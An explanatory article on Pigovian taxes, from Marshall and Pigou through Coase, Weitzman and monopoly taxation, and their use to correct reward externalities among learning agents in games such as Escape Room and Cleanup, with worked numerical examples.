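# Pigovian taxes: correcting externalities in economies and in the rewards of learning agents

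## What an externality is, and why self-interested agents cause them

A Pigovian tax is a charge on an activity that harms people other than the one who chooses it. The charge equals the harm that one more unit of the activity does to everyone else, so whoever makes the choice has to treat that harm as a cost. A Pigovian subsidy pays people for the good their choices do to others. The name comes from the English economist Arthur Cecil Pigou (1877–1959). Carbon taxes and road congestion charges are familiar examples of Pigovian taxes. Artificial intelligence researchers have applied the idea to computer programs that learn from rewards and interfere with one another.

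An externality is an effect of one actor's choice on others that is missing from the actor's own costs, benefits or reward. Factory smoke is the standard harmful case. The owner pays for coal and wages, but the neighbours pay for the extra laundry and spoiled vegetables that the soot causes. A lamp at a front door is a helpful case, because it also lights the street for passers-by, who pay nothing towards it.

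Marginal cost is the cost of one more unit of an activity, and marginal benefit is the gain from it. Suppose one more hour at the furnace brings the factory owner £10, costs £8 in coal and wages, and does £5 of damage to the neighbours. This £5 is the marginal external harm. The private cost of the hour, which the owner pays, is £8, and the social cost, which includes everyone's losses, is £13. The owner gains £2 from the extra hour and so runs the furnace, even though the owner and neighbours together lose £3.

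By contrast, a householder who would get £3 of use from a £4 lamp will not buy it, even if people in the street would gain another £2. Self-interested agents therefore tend to do more harmful activity and less helpful activity than would maximise social welfare, which is the sum of all actors' benefits minus their costs.

### From Marshall to Pigou

The word "external" first had a narrower meaning in this part of economics. Marshall's *Principles of Economics* (first published in 1890) divided the savings from larger production into internal economies, which depend on a single firm's resources and management, and external economies, which depend on the growth of the whole industry. Marshall traced the most important external economies to neighbouring trades that help one another and to steam transport, the telegraph and the printing press. A firm that expands can thus make production slightly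 cheaper for other firms without being paid for it.

Later in the book, Marshall used this to argue against the popular doctrine of the time that free exchange yields the greatest possible satisfaction. Some goods become much cheaper to make as output grows. A bounty (a subsidy) on such goods could lower their price so far that buyers gained more than the bounty cost. Marshall sketched a scheme that would tax goods that become more expensive to make as output grows and spend the money on bounties for those that become cheaper.

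He then cautioned that collecting taxes and running bounties costs money and invites fraud, and that business people might turn "from managing their own businesses to managing those persons who control the bounties". He wrote that his results did not by themselves justify government interference. He also warned that adding up gains and losses in money treats a shilling as worth the same to everyone, though it brings a poor person more happiness than a rich one. This warning applies to every measure of social welfare that is a simple sum.

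Pigou generalized the point in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920; fourth edition 1932). He used the term marginal net product for the yield of one more unit of labour or capital in some use. The private net product is the part of that yield that goes to the investor, while the social net product is the whole yield, including gains and losses to other people.

Investors move resources towards whatever pays them best, and they stop when one more unit would pay the same everywhere. But the nation's total output of goods and services, Pigou's "national dividend", is largest when one more unit yields the same social product everywhere, as an earlier chapter of *The Economics of Welfare* explains. Until it does, moving a unit from a use with a low social yield to one with a high social yield raises the total. The two conditions coincide only where private and social net product are equal. Where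 these differ, self-interested investors put too much into smoky factories and too little into lamps, and Pigou concluded that "certain specific acts of interference" could be expected to make the dividend larger.

Some of the gaps Pigou described arise between two people who have a contract. A tenant farmer near the end of a lease has little reason to improve soil that will soon go back to the landlord, and he noted that farmers often took so much out of the land at the end of a lease that yields suffered for years. A better lease can narrow that gap, for example by compensating departing tenants for their improvements.

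Smoke and street lamps are harder cases because they affect outsiders. A does a paid service for B and incidentally helps or hurts other people, but "payment cannot be exacted from the benefited parties" and the injured cannot claim compensation. Pigou's many examples of harm include game preserves whose rabbits overrun the neighbour's land, motor cars that wear out the roads, and alcohol sales that require more police and prisons. Among the benefits, he ranked scientific research and invention as the most important, since the public soon enjoys most of what they yield.

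When a firm brings in a better machine and cuts its prices, the owners of older machines lose money. Pigou excluded this loss from the social cost of the new machine, because buyers gain as much from the lower prices as the older producers lose. Economists still distinguish harms that occur only through prices from harms like smoke.

No change to the contract between A and B helps the people outside it, so Pigou turned to the State. It could remove the gap with "extraordinary encouragements" or "extraordinary restraints", most obviously bounties and taxes. As examples of taxes, he cited those that nearly all countries put on alcohol, and Britain's petrol duty and motor licence, whose proceeds went to the roads. As examples of encouragements, he cited public money for research and for spreading new farming methods. He did not expect taxes and bounties to be enough everywhere. In a growing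 town each building affects many others, so there he wanted an authority with the power to limit the height and density of houses.

### Agents that learn from their own reward

Pigou's industrialists respond to profit, and programs trained by reinforcement learning respond to a number called the reward. The problem has almost the same structure in both cases.

The program, or agent, acts in an environment step by step. The state is the complete situation at a given moment, for instance where every agent and every apple is. The agent sees all or part of the state and picks an action, such as a move to the left. The environment then passes to a new state and the agent receives a reward, which may be negative. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action for whatever it observes. One run of the task, from start to finish, is an episode, and the return is the total reward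 over an episode, often with later rewards counting for less:

return of agent i = rᵢ(0) + γ·rᵢ(1) + γ²·rᵢ(2) + …

Here rᵢ(t) is agent i's reward at step t, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future rewards count. The agent learns by changing its policy to increase its expected return.

When several agents learn in one environment, each agent's reward can depend on what all of them do. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) defines agent i's reward as a function of the state and all the agents' actions, while each agent learns only from its own observations and reward. Social welfare is the sum of the agents' rewards before any tax or subsidy.

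The externality arises in the learning rule. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses a common method, the policy gradient. After an episode, this method adjusts the probability of each action the agent took by an amount that depends on the return that followed. That return contains the agent's own rewards and any payments it received from others. Without such payments, the other agents' rewards do not enter the calculation. If an action gives the agent a reward of 1 and reduces its neighbour's reward by 5, training makes the action more likely. The neighbour's loss affects the agent's training only if it later lowers the agent's own reward.

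*LOPT* (Hua, Gao and colleagues, 2023), a paper on learning Pigovian taxes, compares learning agents to firms that pollute. An agent that maximises its own reward ignores its effect on the rewards of others, just as a firm that maximises profit ignores the pollution it does not pay for. The paper defines an externality among learning agents as any effect an agent has on the rewards of others that its own reward does not reflect.

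Externalities among learning agents differ from those in an economy in two ways. A typical learning environment has no prices, so Pigou's exception for losses that pass through the market doesn't apply, and any effect an agent has on another's reward counts as an externality. Externalities are also easier to measure in a simulation, because the designer can read every agent's reward, while nobody can directly read how much soot harms each resident of a town.

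A designer who controls all the agents could instead train each of them on the total reward. Yang and colleagues do not use this approach because it does not scale easily to large populations and because self-interested parties may not adopt it.

### Social dilemmas

Externalities do the most damage when everyone causes them at once. In a social dilemma, each actor's best choice for itself leaves all of them worse off. The textbook case is the prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In a common version, each loses 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the other loses 3.

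Whatever the other player does, defecting reduces a player's own loss by 1 and increases the other's by 2. That increase of 2 is the externality. Both players therefore defect and lose 4 in total, when they would have lost only 2 if both had cooperated. The result is an equilibrium, a state in which no actor gains by changing only its own choice, so neither player can fix it alone.

Hughes and colleagues give a more exact definition for larger groups. Each player must do better when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects or when that player alone cooperates. A player must also do better by defecting than by cooperating when few others cooperate (which they call fear), when many others do (which they call greed), or both. The prisoner's dilemma has both fear and greed. The game Stag Hunt has only fear, and mutual cooperation is also an equilibrium there, so the players' difficulty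 is reaching it. This makes the definition a little wider than the everyday one, since a Stag Hunt player who trusts the other to cooperate does best by cooperating.

### Escape Room and Cleanup

Much of the work on taxing learning agents relies on two small games. Yang and colleagues introduced one of them, Escape Room, in 2020. It has N agents and three places: a start, a lever and a door. At each step, an agent either moves or stays where it is, and staying gives a reward of 0. The door opens only if at least M agents pull the lever, and each agent that pulls it receives a reward of −1. If fewer than M agents pull it, the door stays shut and every agent that moves receives −1. An agent that goes through the open door receives 10 and ends the episode, which otherwise ends after five steps.

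The total is highest when M agents are at the lever and all the others are at the door, which gives 10 × (N − M) − M. For two agents and one puller that is 9, and for three agents and two pullers it is 8. (Hua and colleagues print these two figures the other way round.) For five agents and two pullers it is 28, which matches the optimum in *IQ-Flow* (2023), another paper on incentives for learning agents.

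In a single step of the two-agent game, pulling the lever brings an agent −1 whatever the other one does, and staying put brings 0. So neither pulls, the door stays shut, and the total is 0 when it could have been 9. By not pulling, an agent saves 1 and deprives the other of 10. The higher total would not by itself make both agents better off, because the puller would still end up with −1, worse than if nobody had moved. Both come out ahead only if the agent at the door gives the puller more than 1 and less than 10 of its winnings.

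In 2020, Yang and colleagues ran each version of their experiment 20 times. Plain self-interested learners either stayed at the start or walked to the closed door, and their total was negative. Agents that could learn to reward one another came close to 9 and 8. Hua and colleagues later reached the optimum as well, using learned taxes.

Cleanup, which Hughes and colleagues described in 2018, resembles a small video game. Five agents move around a map with an apple field on one side and a body of water on the other. Each apple is worth 1 to the agent that collects it. Waste builds up in the water and slows the growth of apples, and above a certain level none grow. Every episode begins just past that level, so no apples grow until an agent clears some of the waste. Agents clear waste by firing a cleaning beam, which earns them no reward and keeps them away from the apples.

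An agent does better in the field as long as someone else is cleaning. If every agent stays there, they all get nothing. To check that the game is a social dilemma, Hughes and colleagues took the cleaning beam away from some agents, encouraged the rest to clean with a small group reward, and compared the earnings of the two kinds. The payoffs fitted their definition of a social dilemma. Their plain learners failed to find a good outcome for the group.

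Cleanup also involves delay, a difficulty that Escape Room mostly lacks. In Escape Room, pulling a lever opens the door at once, whereas cleaning in Cleanup produces apples that appear later and that other agents may pick. A learner has to connect cleaning with the apples from noisy experience while the other agents are also changing their behaviour.

Results in Cleanup depend on the size of the game. Yang and colleagues used a reduced version with two agents, maps of 7 by 7 and 10 by 10 cells, and episodes of 50 steps. Plain learners learned to clean there and then competed with each other for the apples, probably because an agent with only one competitor on a small map can still pick many of the apples its own cleaning produces. With five agents, most of the benefit goes to others. Hua and colleagues tested both sizes. Their five-agent version is the harder test of a tax, and it uses a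 map of 18 by 25 cells where apples grow back much more slowly.

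## Deciding whether a tax is the right correction

Pigou wanted the State to tax harm that falls on outsiders, but there are other ways to correct an externality. The people who suffer can bargain with whoever causes the harm and pay them to stop. A regulator can cap the harmful activity. The parties can sign a contract that bases payments on what each does later.

Bargaining uses what people know about their own gains and losses, but someone has to negotiate. A tax can cover any number of polluters without negotiation if the regulator can estimate the harm. A cap fixes the total amount of the activity but leaves the cost of meeting it uncertain. A contract protects whoever has to act first from a broken promise, but someone has to enforce it.

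### Coase's argument for bargaining

The best-known argument against the tax is in *The Problem of Social Cost*, by the economist Ronald Coase (1960). Coase saw harm as reciprocal, meaning that both parties contribute to it. In one English court case, a confectioner's machinery disturbed a doctor who had built a consulting room next to it. Stopping the machinery would spare the doctor but hurt the confectioner, and there would have been no conflict if either had worked somewhere else. Coase therefore thought the useful question was which loss was larger.

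Coase's main example is a rancher whose cattle stray onto a neighbouring farm. One steer destroys $1 of crops a year, two destroy $3, three destroy $6 and four destroy $10, so the third steer adds $3 of damage.

If the law makes the rancher pay for damaged crops, a third steer adds $3 to the rancher's bill. If the law lets the cattle roam, the farmer would pay up to $3 to have the herd cut from three to two, so a rancher who keeps the third steer gives up that $3. The steer costs the rancher $3 in both cases, so the rancher keeps it if it earns $4 and gets rid of it if it earns $2. The law determines who pays whom, but the herd is the same size under either rule.

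According to the Coase theorem, if rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, the parties reach the arrangement with the highest total value, whoever holds the rights initially.

People who bargain can also find solutions that a regulator might miss. Suppose the farmer makes a profit of $2 a year from a field where the cattle do $3 of damage, and the rancher must pay for the damage. Both gain if the rancher pays the farmer between $2 and $3 to leave the field unplanted. Once the herd reaches four, a fence at $9 a year is cheaper than $10 of lost crops.

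A tax on the polluter alone can rule out cheaper solutions in which the victims avoid the harm. Coase imagined a factory whose smoke does $100 of damage a year. A device that prevents the smoke costs $90 a year, but the residents could avoid the harm by moving away, for $40 a year. A $100 tax makes the owner install the device, so society spends $90 a year on a problem it could have solved for $40.

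This objection applies to a tax equal to the damage that residents suffer if they stay. A tax of $40 would produce the right outcome, because the owner would pay it and keep emitting smoke, and the residents, who receive none of the money, would move. Coase accepted that a tax could work if it matched the fall in the total value of production, but he could not imagine how anyone would collect the data.

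He also objected that each person who settles near the factory increases the damage, and therefore the tax, but has no reason to consider that cost. So although there may be too much smoke and too few residents without the tax, imposing it may lead to "too little smoke and too many people".

### Where bargaining breaks down

Coase recognized that bargaining has costs. People have to find out whom to deal with, negotiate, draw up an agreement and check that the other side keeps to it. If this costs more than they would gain from the deal, they make no deal, and the outcome depends on who held the legal right at the start.

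Bargaining is much harder when many people are harmed. If an extra hour at the furnace does £5 of damage spread evenly over 500 neighbours, each loses a penny. Nobody will hire a lawyer over a penny, and each can hope that the others will pay the owner to stop, so raising the money is itself a social dilemma. Coase conceded that government regulation could well do better in the usual case of smoke, where many people are involved. He added that regulation is also expensive and open to political pressure, so doing nothing is sometimes best. One owner could also buy both businesses and count both sets of losses.

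Private information can prevent a bargain even between two parties. Suppose the furnace owner has the right to make smoke and an extra hour costs the neighbours £5. The hour is worth either £1 or £4 to the owner, who knows which, while the neighbours think the two equally likely. An offer just above £4 always stops the furnace and leaves the neighbours about £1 better off. An offer just above £1 works only half the time but then leaves them about £4 better off, for an average gain of about £2. So they make the low offer. Half the time the owner refuses it and the furnace runs, doing £5 of harm for a gain of £4.

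In Denmark, farmers had the right to pollute, and waterworks could pay them to stop. *Learning to Mitigate Externalities* (Scheid, Capitaine and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2012 analysis of these negotiations that found the Coase theorem failed there. The analysis attributed much of the failure to strategic behaviour and to each side's ignorance of what the other knew.

### A price or a quantity

When bargaining is hopeless, a regulator still has to choose between a tax and a cap. The standard rule comes from Weitzman's 1974 article *Prices vs. Quantities*, which treats clean-up as the good the regulator wants. A tax on pollution then works as a price for clean-up, since a firm saves the tax on each tonne it cleans up, and a cap works as an order to clean up a certain amount.

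Let q be the amount of clean-up in tonnes, C(q) its cost and B(q) its benefit. The best amount is where the cost of cleaning up one more tonne equals the benefit. A regulator who knew both curves could achieve this amount either by ordering it or by setting the price per tonne at which the firm would choose it.

In practice the regulator has to act on an estimate, and the firm learns its true costs afterwards. If clean-up turns out to be expensive, a firm facing a price does less of it, while a firm under an order does the amount it was told to. The ideal response usually lies somewhere between. Weitzman calculated how much better the price does on average:

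Δ = σ²·B″ / (2·C″²) + σ² / (2·C″) = σ²·(B″ + C″) / (2·C″²)

Here σ² is the average squared error in the regulator's estimate of marginal cost. C″ is the slope of marginal cost, or how fast the cost of one more tonne rises. B″ is the slope of marginal benefit, which is negative because each additional tonne is worth less than the one before. The formula holds when both slopes are roughly constant near the target.

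The price does better than the cap when Δ is positive, which happens when marginal cost is steeper than marginal benefit, and worse when marginal benefit is steeper.

Suppose the regulator expects the best amount to clean to be 10 tonnes, where marginal cost and marginal benefit are both £20 a tonne, but marginal cost may turn out £6 higher or lower. Marginal cost rises by £2 with each tonne. If marginal benefit falls by £1 with each tonne, the ideal amount when costs are high is 8 tonnes. The firm cleans 7 tonnes under a £20 price and 10 under the order, so the price comes closer, and Δ is £4.50. If marginal benefit falls by £4 with each tonne instead, the ideal amount is 9 tonnes. The firm still cleans 7 under the price, so the order comes closer, and Δ is −£9.

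A cap suits harms with a threshold, because when a small miss does great damage, hitting the target exactly is worth paying more for. Weitzman's examples include the level of pollution at which a river becomes unfit for swimming. A price suits harms where each tonne does about as much damage as the last.

A further advantage of a tax over separate orders to each firm is that, when there are many firms, a single price leads those with low costs to cut pollution more. Separate orders don't reflect these differences in cost. Regulators can get much of this benefit under a cap by letting firms trade permits, though trading has problems when there are few firms. *The role of information and market concentration in regulation* (Karp, 2025) shows that large polluters then bid low to hold down the permit price, so some permits don't go to the firms that need them most.

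The regulator's uncertainty about benefits has no effect on Δ unless it is linked to the uncertainty about costs. If clean-up tends to be most expensive when it is most valuable, a tax leads firms to do less of it at those times. Karp gives a rule that includes this link, for a large number of firms, under which a tax is the better choice if and only if 1 − 2λ > W. W is the slope of marginal damage divided by the slope of marginal clean-up cost, and λ measures how far an unexpected rise in costs goes along with a rise in damage. The rule is the same as Weitzman's when the two are unrelated, since λ is then 0, and a tax is never the better choice when λ is 0.5 or more.

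One more tonne of carbon dioxide adds little to the stock already in the air, and Karp and Traeger, in *Taxes Versus Quantities Reassessed*, report general agreement that the gas's marginal damage curve is very flat. Weitzman's original rule therefore favours a carbon tax. But Karp argues that a positive λ should be the normal assumption for pollutants that build up over time, which weakens the case for a tax.

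Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, found that the original rule still applies to each of several governments that consider one another's policies when setting their own, if their uncertainties are independent. But the rule compares only a fixed price with a fixed quantity, and newer designs fall between the two. Karp and Traeger (2025), in *Smart Cap*, describe a cap that changes with the market price of permits and so responds to what firms have learned about their costs. Robert Stavins, in *Environmental and Energy Policy and the Economy* (2020), argues that such design details can matter more than the choice between a carbon tax and tradable permits.

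The same argument has begun over AI companies' use of computing. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, propose a cap with tradable allowances. They object to an earlier proposal to tax data centres $0.052 per kilowatt-hour, because it would burden those running on clean energy as much as the rest and might drive companies abroad. The first objection is to taxing electricity rather than the emissions that cause the harm. A cap on computing would have the same fault unless the allowances accounted for the energy source.

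### Bargaining between agents that are still learning

The textbook Coase theorem assumes that both parties know what every outcome is worth to them, which learning agents don't know at the start. Scheid and colleagues asked in 2024 whether the theorem still holds when both parties have to learn their own preferences as they bargain.

Their setting is a bandit problem, named after slot machines. In each round a player picks one of K actions, receives a random reward and gradually learns which action pays best on average. There are two players. The upstream player's reward depends only on its own action, while the downstream player's reward depends on both actions, like that of a fishery below a factory. The researchers measure the damage to the pair as a regret:

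welfare regret after T rounds = T × (best possible total reward per round) − (total reward the players earned)

If this grows more slowly than T, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero and the players end up close to the social optimum.

Without payments, an upstream player that learns well settles on the action that is best for itself. If that action is not the best one for the pair, welfare regret grows in proportion to T, however well the downstream player learns.

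Scheid and colleagues then let the downstream player offer a payment each round for a particular upstream action. Suppose action A gives the upstream player 0.8 and the downstream player 0.1, while B gives them 0.5 and 0.9 respectively. The upstream player loses 0.3 by switching to B, so the downstream player must offer that much. The switch raises total reward from 0.9 to 1.4, and the downstream player keeps the whole gain of 0.5 after making the payment.

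The downstream player has to discover that 0.3. The method, BELGIC, holds one offer steady for many rounds, counts how often the upstream player refuses, and then raises or lowers the offer, roughly halving the range of possible prices each time. Once it has a price for every action, it adds a small margin and uses an ordinary bandit algorithm to find the action most worth buying. If the upstream player uses UCB, a common algorithm, welfare regret grows no faster than about K·log(T)·T^(3/4), so the average loss per round goes to zero, though slowly.

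They also simulated two firms with ten output levels over five million rounds. The upstream firm's own profit was highest at an output of 5, but the combined profit was highest at 8, so the upstream firm's output benefited the other firm. With payments, the upstream firm moved to the social optimum of 8. For runs of this length, the simulation is better evidence than the theorem, because the proved limit on regret is still higher than any loss possible with rewards between 0 and 1.

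The result removes ignorance, one of the obstacles in the Danish case, but not strategic behaviour. It assumes that the upstream player soon takes whichever option pays best under a steady offer. A cleverer player could refuse good offers for a while to drive up the price. The result also covers only two players, and Scheid and colleagues leave larger groups to future work.

### Contracts that change the reward

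If agents choose whether to transfer reward each round, the transfers can stop at any time. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) instead gave learning agents binding contracts. One agent proposes a rule that moves reward between agents depending on what they do, and any agent can veto it. If all accept, the environment applies the rule automatically. The agents may still act as they like, but they cannot avoid the transfers.

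Their example is the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, where a lone defector loses nothing and the other player loses 3. Under the contract, a defector pays the other player 1.5. A lone defector and the player it exploits now lose 1.5 each. If both defect, the payments cancel. Cooperating is then better whatever the other player does. Both accept the contract because they will lose 1 each with it and 2 each without it.

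Under the contract, any payment above 1 would stop a player from defecting, since defecting gains the player only 1. A Pigovian tax of 2, the full harm to the other player, would also stop it. But the contract needs no outside authority to set the rate, and its payments go to the injured player.

The general theorem covers games in which every agent sees the complete state. If agents can write sufficiently detailed contracts and only one of them makes proposals, every equilibrium that doesn't rely on empty threats maximises social welfare. In the proof, the proposer offers the others just enough to make them accept and keeps the entire gain. If two or more agents can propose, the guarantee fails, because an agent may use an early contract to strengthen its position before the next proposal.

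Christoffersen and colleagues tested groups of two, four and eight agents in five games. In Cleanup, the contract gave an agent up to 0.2 in reward for each piece of waste it removed, deducted from the other agents' rewards. In a traffic game, an ambulance that lost 100 for every step of delay could transfer reward to the cars ahead, which lost only 1 per step, to let it through. Ordinary training was enough for the simple games but struggled in Cleanup with four or eight agents. A two-stage method did better by first training agents under randomly chosen contracts, so that they learned what each contract was worth, and then teaching them which to propose and accept. In the three more complex games, it matched or beat a single controller trained to run all the agents, except in a two-agent game where the agents rarely interfered with each other.

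The researchers wrote the form of each contract by hand, and the agents chose only the size of the payment. The researchers therefore already knew that cleaning was the action to reward, which is much of what a regulator would need to know to set a tax or subsidy.

Large language models can write the terms of their own agreements. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them in four social dilemmas, and without any remedy all six defected throughout. It then compared four remedies: repeating the game, publishing each player's record, letting a mediator play on the players' behalf, and contracts. Contracts and mediators produced the most cooperation. Cooperation increased further in a simulated population where higher-earning models became more common, so cooperation did not depend on the models being generous.

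In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had pairs of models negotiate freely in a board game. Each player needs coloured chips to cross the board, and the other player often holds them. Without contracts, players broke 32% of their promises to pay for each other's moves. When a program enforced the agreed terms, the pairs' combined score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum.

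On boards where each player needed the other, both finished 79% of the time with contracts in code, 61% with no contracts, and 46% with contracts in ordinary language. The ordinary-language contracts covered about as many squares as the coded ones, but they seldom covered enough, and the models then turned down further trades on the grounds that they already had an agreement. On boards where only one player needed help, contracts in code raised that player's score by 68% and did not significantly change the stronger player's score. The models were not the strongest of 2026, each played only against a copy of itself, and most played each board once, so the exact percentages may not carry over to newer systems.

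Wyse and colleagues mention a hope among economists for a "Coasean Singularity", in which AI agents lower the cost of bargaining so much that tailor-made agreements become common. This would remove one of Coase's obstacles, but it would not by itself reveal what the other side is willing to accept.

### Enforcing a cap with a toll

A designer can order a factory to clean up 10 tonnes, but cannot directly control self-interested drivers who choose their own routes. *Tolling for Constraint Satisfaction in Markov Decision Process Congestion Games* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2019) showed how to enforce a cap on crowd size by changing only the rewards.

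In a Markov decision process, the step-by-step setting from the previous section, the next state depends only on the current state and action. In the congestion game, a very large population faces such a process, and an action's reward falls as more agents choose it. Li and colleagues use the fact that the game's equilibrium also maximises a single function F of how the population is distributed.

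The designer first finds the spread that maximises F while respecting the cap. This calculation also yields the cap's multiplier, τ, which is the amount F would rise if the cap were one unit looser. The designer then changes the reward for the crowded action:

new reward = old reward − τ

So the multiplier is the toll. Li and colleagues proved that the equilibrium of the game with the toll respects the cap.

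Suppose that 10,000 drivers choose between two roads. Road A earns each of its drivers £20, less £1 for every thousand drivers on it, and road B earns £14, less £1 per thousand. Without a toll, 8,000 take road A and everyone earns £12. The city wants at most 6,000 on road A, to keep a neighbourhood quiet. With 6,000 on A, road A pays £14 and road B pays £10, so drivers would switch back to A. A £4 toll on A removes the difference, and £4 is also the cap's multiplier.

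The toll enforces whatever cap the designer has chosen, so it is not necessarily a Pigovian tax. In this example, a £3 toll would put 6,500 drivers on road A and maximise the drivers' combined earnings before tolls. The extra £1 makes the neighbourhood quieter, and whether that justifies charging it depends on how much the noise harms residents.

The same method can enforce a minimum. Li and colleagues simulated ride-share drivers in Seattle for a company that wanted a minimum number of them downtown, and the multiplier became a payment to drivers instead of a toll. In both cases the designer has to know how rewards fall as crowds grow. If the estimate is wrong, the toll will miss the cap, and the designer faces Weitzman's question of how much damage a miss does. A wrong estimate matters less if the designer can watch the crowd and keep changing the toll. Weitzman noted that the choice between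 price and quantity stops mattering when a regulator can adjust either one continually and agents respond at once.

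## Setting the rate of the tax

Pigou's rule sets the tax equal to the marginal external harm, but that harm usually changes with the amount of the activity. For example, one more lorry delays other drivers much more on a jammed street than on a quiet one. A regulator should therefore use the marginal harm at the output that is best for society. This can be well below the marginal harm at the output firms choose before the tax.

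### Deriving the rate

Let Q be the output of some good. B(Q) is its total benefit to buyers, C(Q) its total cost to producers and H(Q) the total harm to outsiders. Social welfare is

W(Q) = B(Q) − C(Q) − H(Q)

Welfare is highest at the output Q* where one more unit adds exactly as much benefit as it adds cost and harm. With a prime for the marginal value, that is

B′(Q*) = C′(Q*) + H′(Q*)

Now take a competitive market, one with so many firms that none can influence the price. Buyers go on buying until their marginal benefit falls to the price, and firms go on producing until their marginal cost plus the tax t rises to it. Nobody considers H, so output settles where

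B′(Q) = C′(Q) + t

The two conditions give the same output only if the tax t equals H′(Q*), the marginal damage at the optimal quantity. According to *The Use of Regression Statistics to Analyze Imperfect Pricing Policies* (Jacobsen, Knittel and colleagues, 2018), this rule requires that the regulator know that marginal damage and that the market have no other failure.

Suppose buyers will pay £(100 − Q) for the Qth unit, which costs firms £(20 + Q) to produce and does £0.5Q of harm to others. Without a tax, output is 40, where buyers' marginal benefit and firms' marginal cost are both £60. The best output solves 100 − Q = 20 + Q + 0.5Q, which gives 32. The tax should equal the marginal harm at that output, which is £16. Buyers then pay £68 a unit and firms keep £52.

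The gain comes from the eight units that firms no longer make. Including the harm, the fortieth unit cost £20 more than it was worth to its buyer. This excess falls steadily to zero at the thirty-second unit, so the loss avoided is the area of a triangle, ½ × 8 × £20 = £80.

A regulator who measured the harm before introducing the tax would find £20 and set the rate too high. Output would fall to 30, but society would lose only £5 compared with the best outcome.

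| Tax per unit | Output | Marginal harm at that output | Social welfare | Loss compared with the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £0 | 40 | £20 | £1,200 | £80 |
| £8 | 36 | £18 | £1,260 | £20 |
| £16 | 32 | £16 | £1,280 | £0 |
| £20 | 30 | £15 | £1,275 | £5 |
| £32 | 24 | £12 | £1,200 | £80 |

The loss grows with the square of the error in the rate, so large errors do far more harm than small ones. A tax at half the right rate achieves three quarters of the gain, while a tax at twice the right rate is no better than none. The regulator who started at £20 could also measure the harm again at the new output, find £15, and adjust the tax to match. After a few more rounds, the rate would be very close to £16.

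If every unit did the same harm, as is nearly the case for carbon dioxide, the harm per unit would be the same before and after the tax, so the regulator could measure it at either point.

The tax in this example raises £16 × 32 = £512, although the total harm from 32 units is only £256, because the early units do little harm but are taxed at the same rate as the last one. A Pigovian tax is meant to influence the decision about the next unit, and its revenue can be much more or less than the cost of compensating the victims.

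### Pigou's two roads

Pigou also gave a traffic example, which *Real-time Adaptive Tolling Scheme for Optimized Social Welfare in Traffic Networks* (Sharon, Hanna and colleagues, 2017) works through before presenting its own tolls. A fixed number of drivers want to get from one town to another, by either a highway or a narrow shortcut. The highway takes 1 hour however many drivers use it. The shortcut takes x hours when a share x of the drivers use it.

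As long as some drivers are on the highway, the shortcut is faster, so more drivers switch to it. In equilibrium they all take the shortcut and all need 1 hour, as if it did not exist. The average time for any split is

average time = x·x + (1 − x)·1

This is lowest at x = 0.5. Half the drivers then need half an hour, the other half need an hour, and the average is 0.75 hours.

A driver who joins the shortcut spends x hours on the road and also slows down everyone already there. Sharon and colleagues describe the marginal-cost toll as the total delay the driver causes everyone else. It equals the amount of traffic multiplied by the extra time each additional unit of traffic causes, which on the shortcut is x × 1 = x, measured in hours of a driver's time. A driver on the shortcut now spends x hours and pays a toll worth x hours, for a total of 2x, compared with 1 hour on the highway. The two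 are equal at x = 0.5, where the toll is 0.5.

On these roads, setting the toll by the harm at the untolled level of traffic is a serious mistake. With every driver on the shortcut, the marginal harm is 1. A fixed toll of 1 would empty the shortcut, since even a driver alone on it would do no better than on the highway. The average time would be 1 hour, the same as without a toll, whereas this mistake in the market for goods cost £5 out of £80.

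The right toll also depends on where people are going. Sharon and colleagues add a second destination that takes only half an hour to reach by highway. If every driver were going there, it would be best for a quarter of them to take the shortcut, and the right toll would be 0.25. This is one reason to adjust tolls as traffic changes.

With the toll of 0.5, each driver still bears a cost of 1, either as an hour on the highway or as half an hour plus the toll. The whole gain of 0.25 per driver goes to toll revenue, so drivers benefit only if the money comes back to them in some form.

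The price of anarchy measures how much worse a group does when its members act in their own interest. It is the total cost in equilibrium, or in the worst equilibrium if there are several, divided by the lowest possible total cost. Here it is 1 ÷ 0.75 = 4/3. Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved in 2002 that the ratio is at most 4/3 in any road network where the time on each road rises in a straight line with its traffic.

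Real roads often jam more suddenly. If the shortcut took x⁴ hours, all drivers would still use it and need an hour, but the best split would put about 67% of them on it, for an average of 0.465 hours. The price of anarchy would be about 2.15 and the right toll 0.8. A well-chosen toll can greatly reduce the average travel time when the price of anarchy is high, but cannot reduce it when the price of anarchy is 1.

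When several roads are congested, a toll on only one of them must account for the harm that diverted drivers do on the others. In the earlier example of 10,000 drivers on roads A and B, the toll on A that maximised their combined earnings was £3. With 6,500 drivers on A and 3,500 on B, one more driver costs the others £6.50 on A and £3.50 on B. The £3 toll is the difference between these two amounts.

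### When the seller is a monopolist

The derivation assumed that firms cannot influence the price. James Buchanan's *External Diseconomies, Corrective Taxes, and Market Structure* (1969) showed that a tax equal to marginal harm can reduce welfare when the polluter is a monopolist, because a monopolist already produces too little.

Suppose a single firm supplies the whole market in the earlier example. To sell one more unit, it has to lower the price on all the others, so an extra unit brings in only £(100 − 2Q), less than the £(100 − Q) the buyer pays. The firm stops where this extra revenue equals its marginal cost of £(20 + Q), at an output of 26.7. The best output is still 32, so the monopolist produces too little even when the harm is counted.

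A tax of £16 makes the firm cut output to 21.3, which raises the loss compared with the best outcome from about £36 to about £142. The same tax produced a gain of £80 in the competitive market. To get an output of 32, the regulator has to give the firm a subsidy of £16 a unit, because at that output an extra unit brings in £36 and costs £52 to make.

For a monopolist the general rule is

rate = marginal external harm − (price − marginal revenue), at the best output

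where marginal revenue is what one more unit adds to the firm's takings. In the example that is £16 − (£68 − £36) = −£16. The result would be different for a dirtier product. If marginal harm were £2Q, the best output would be 20, the marginal harm there £40 and the second term £20. The regulator should then tax the monopolist, but at £20, half the harm.

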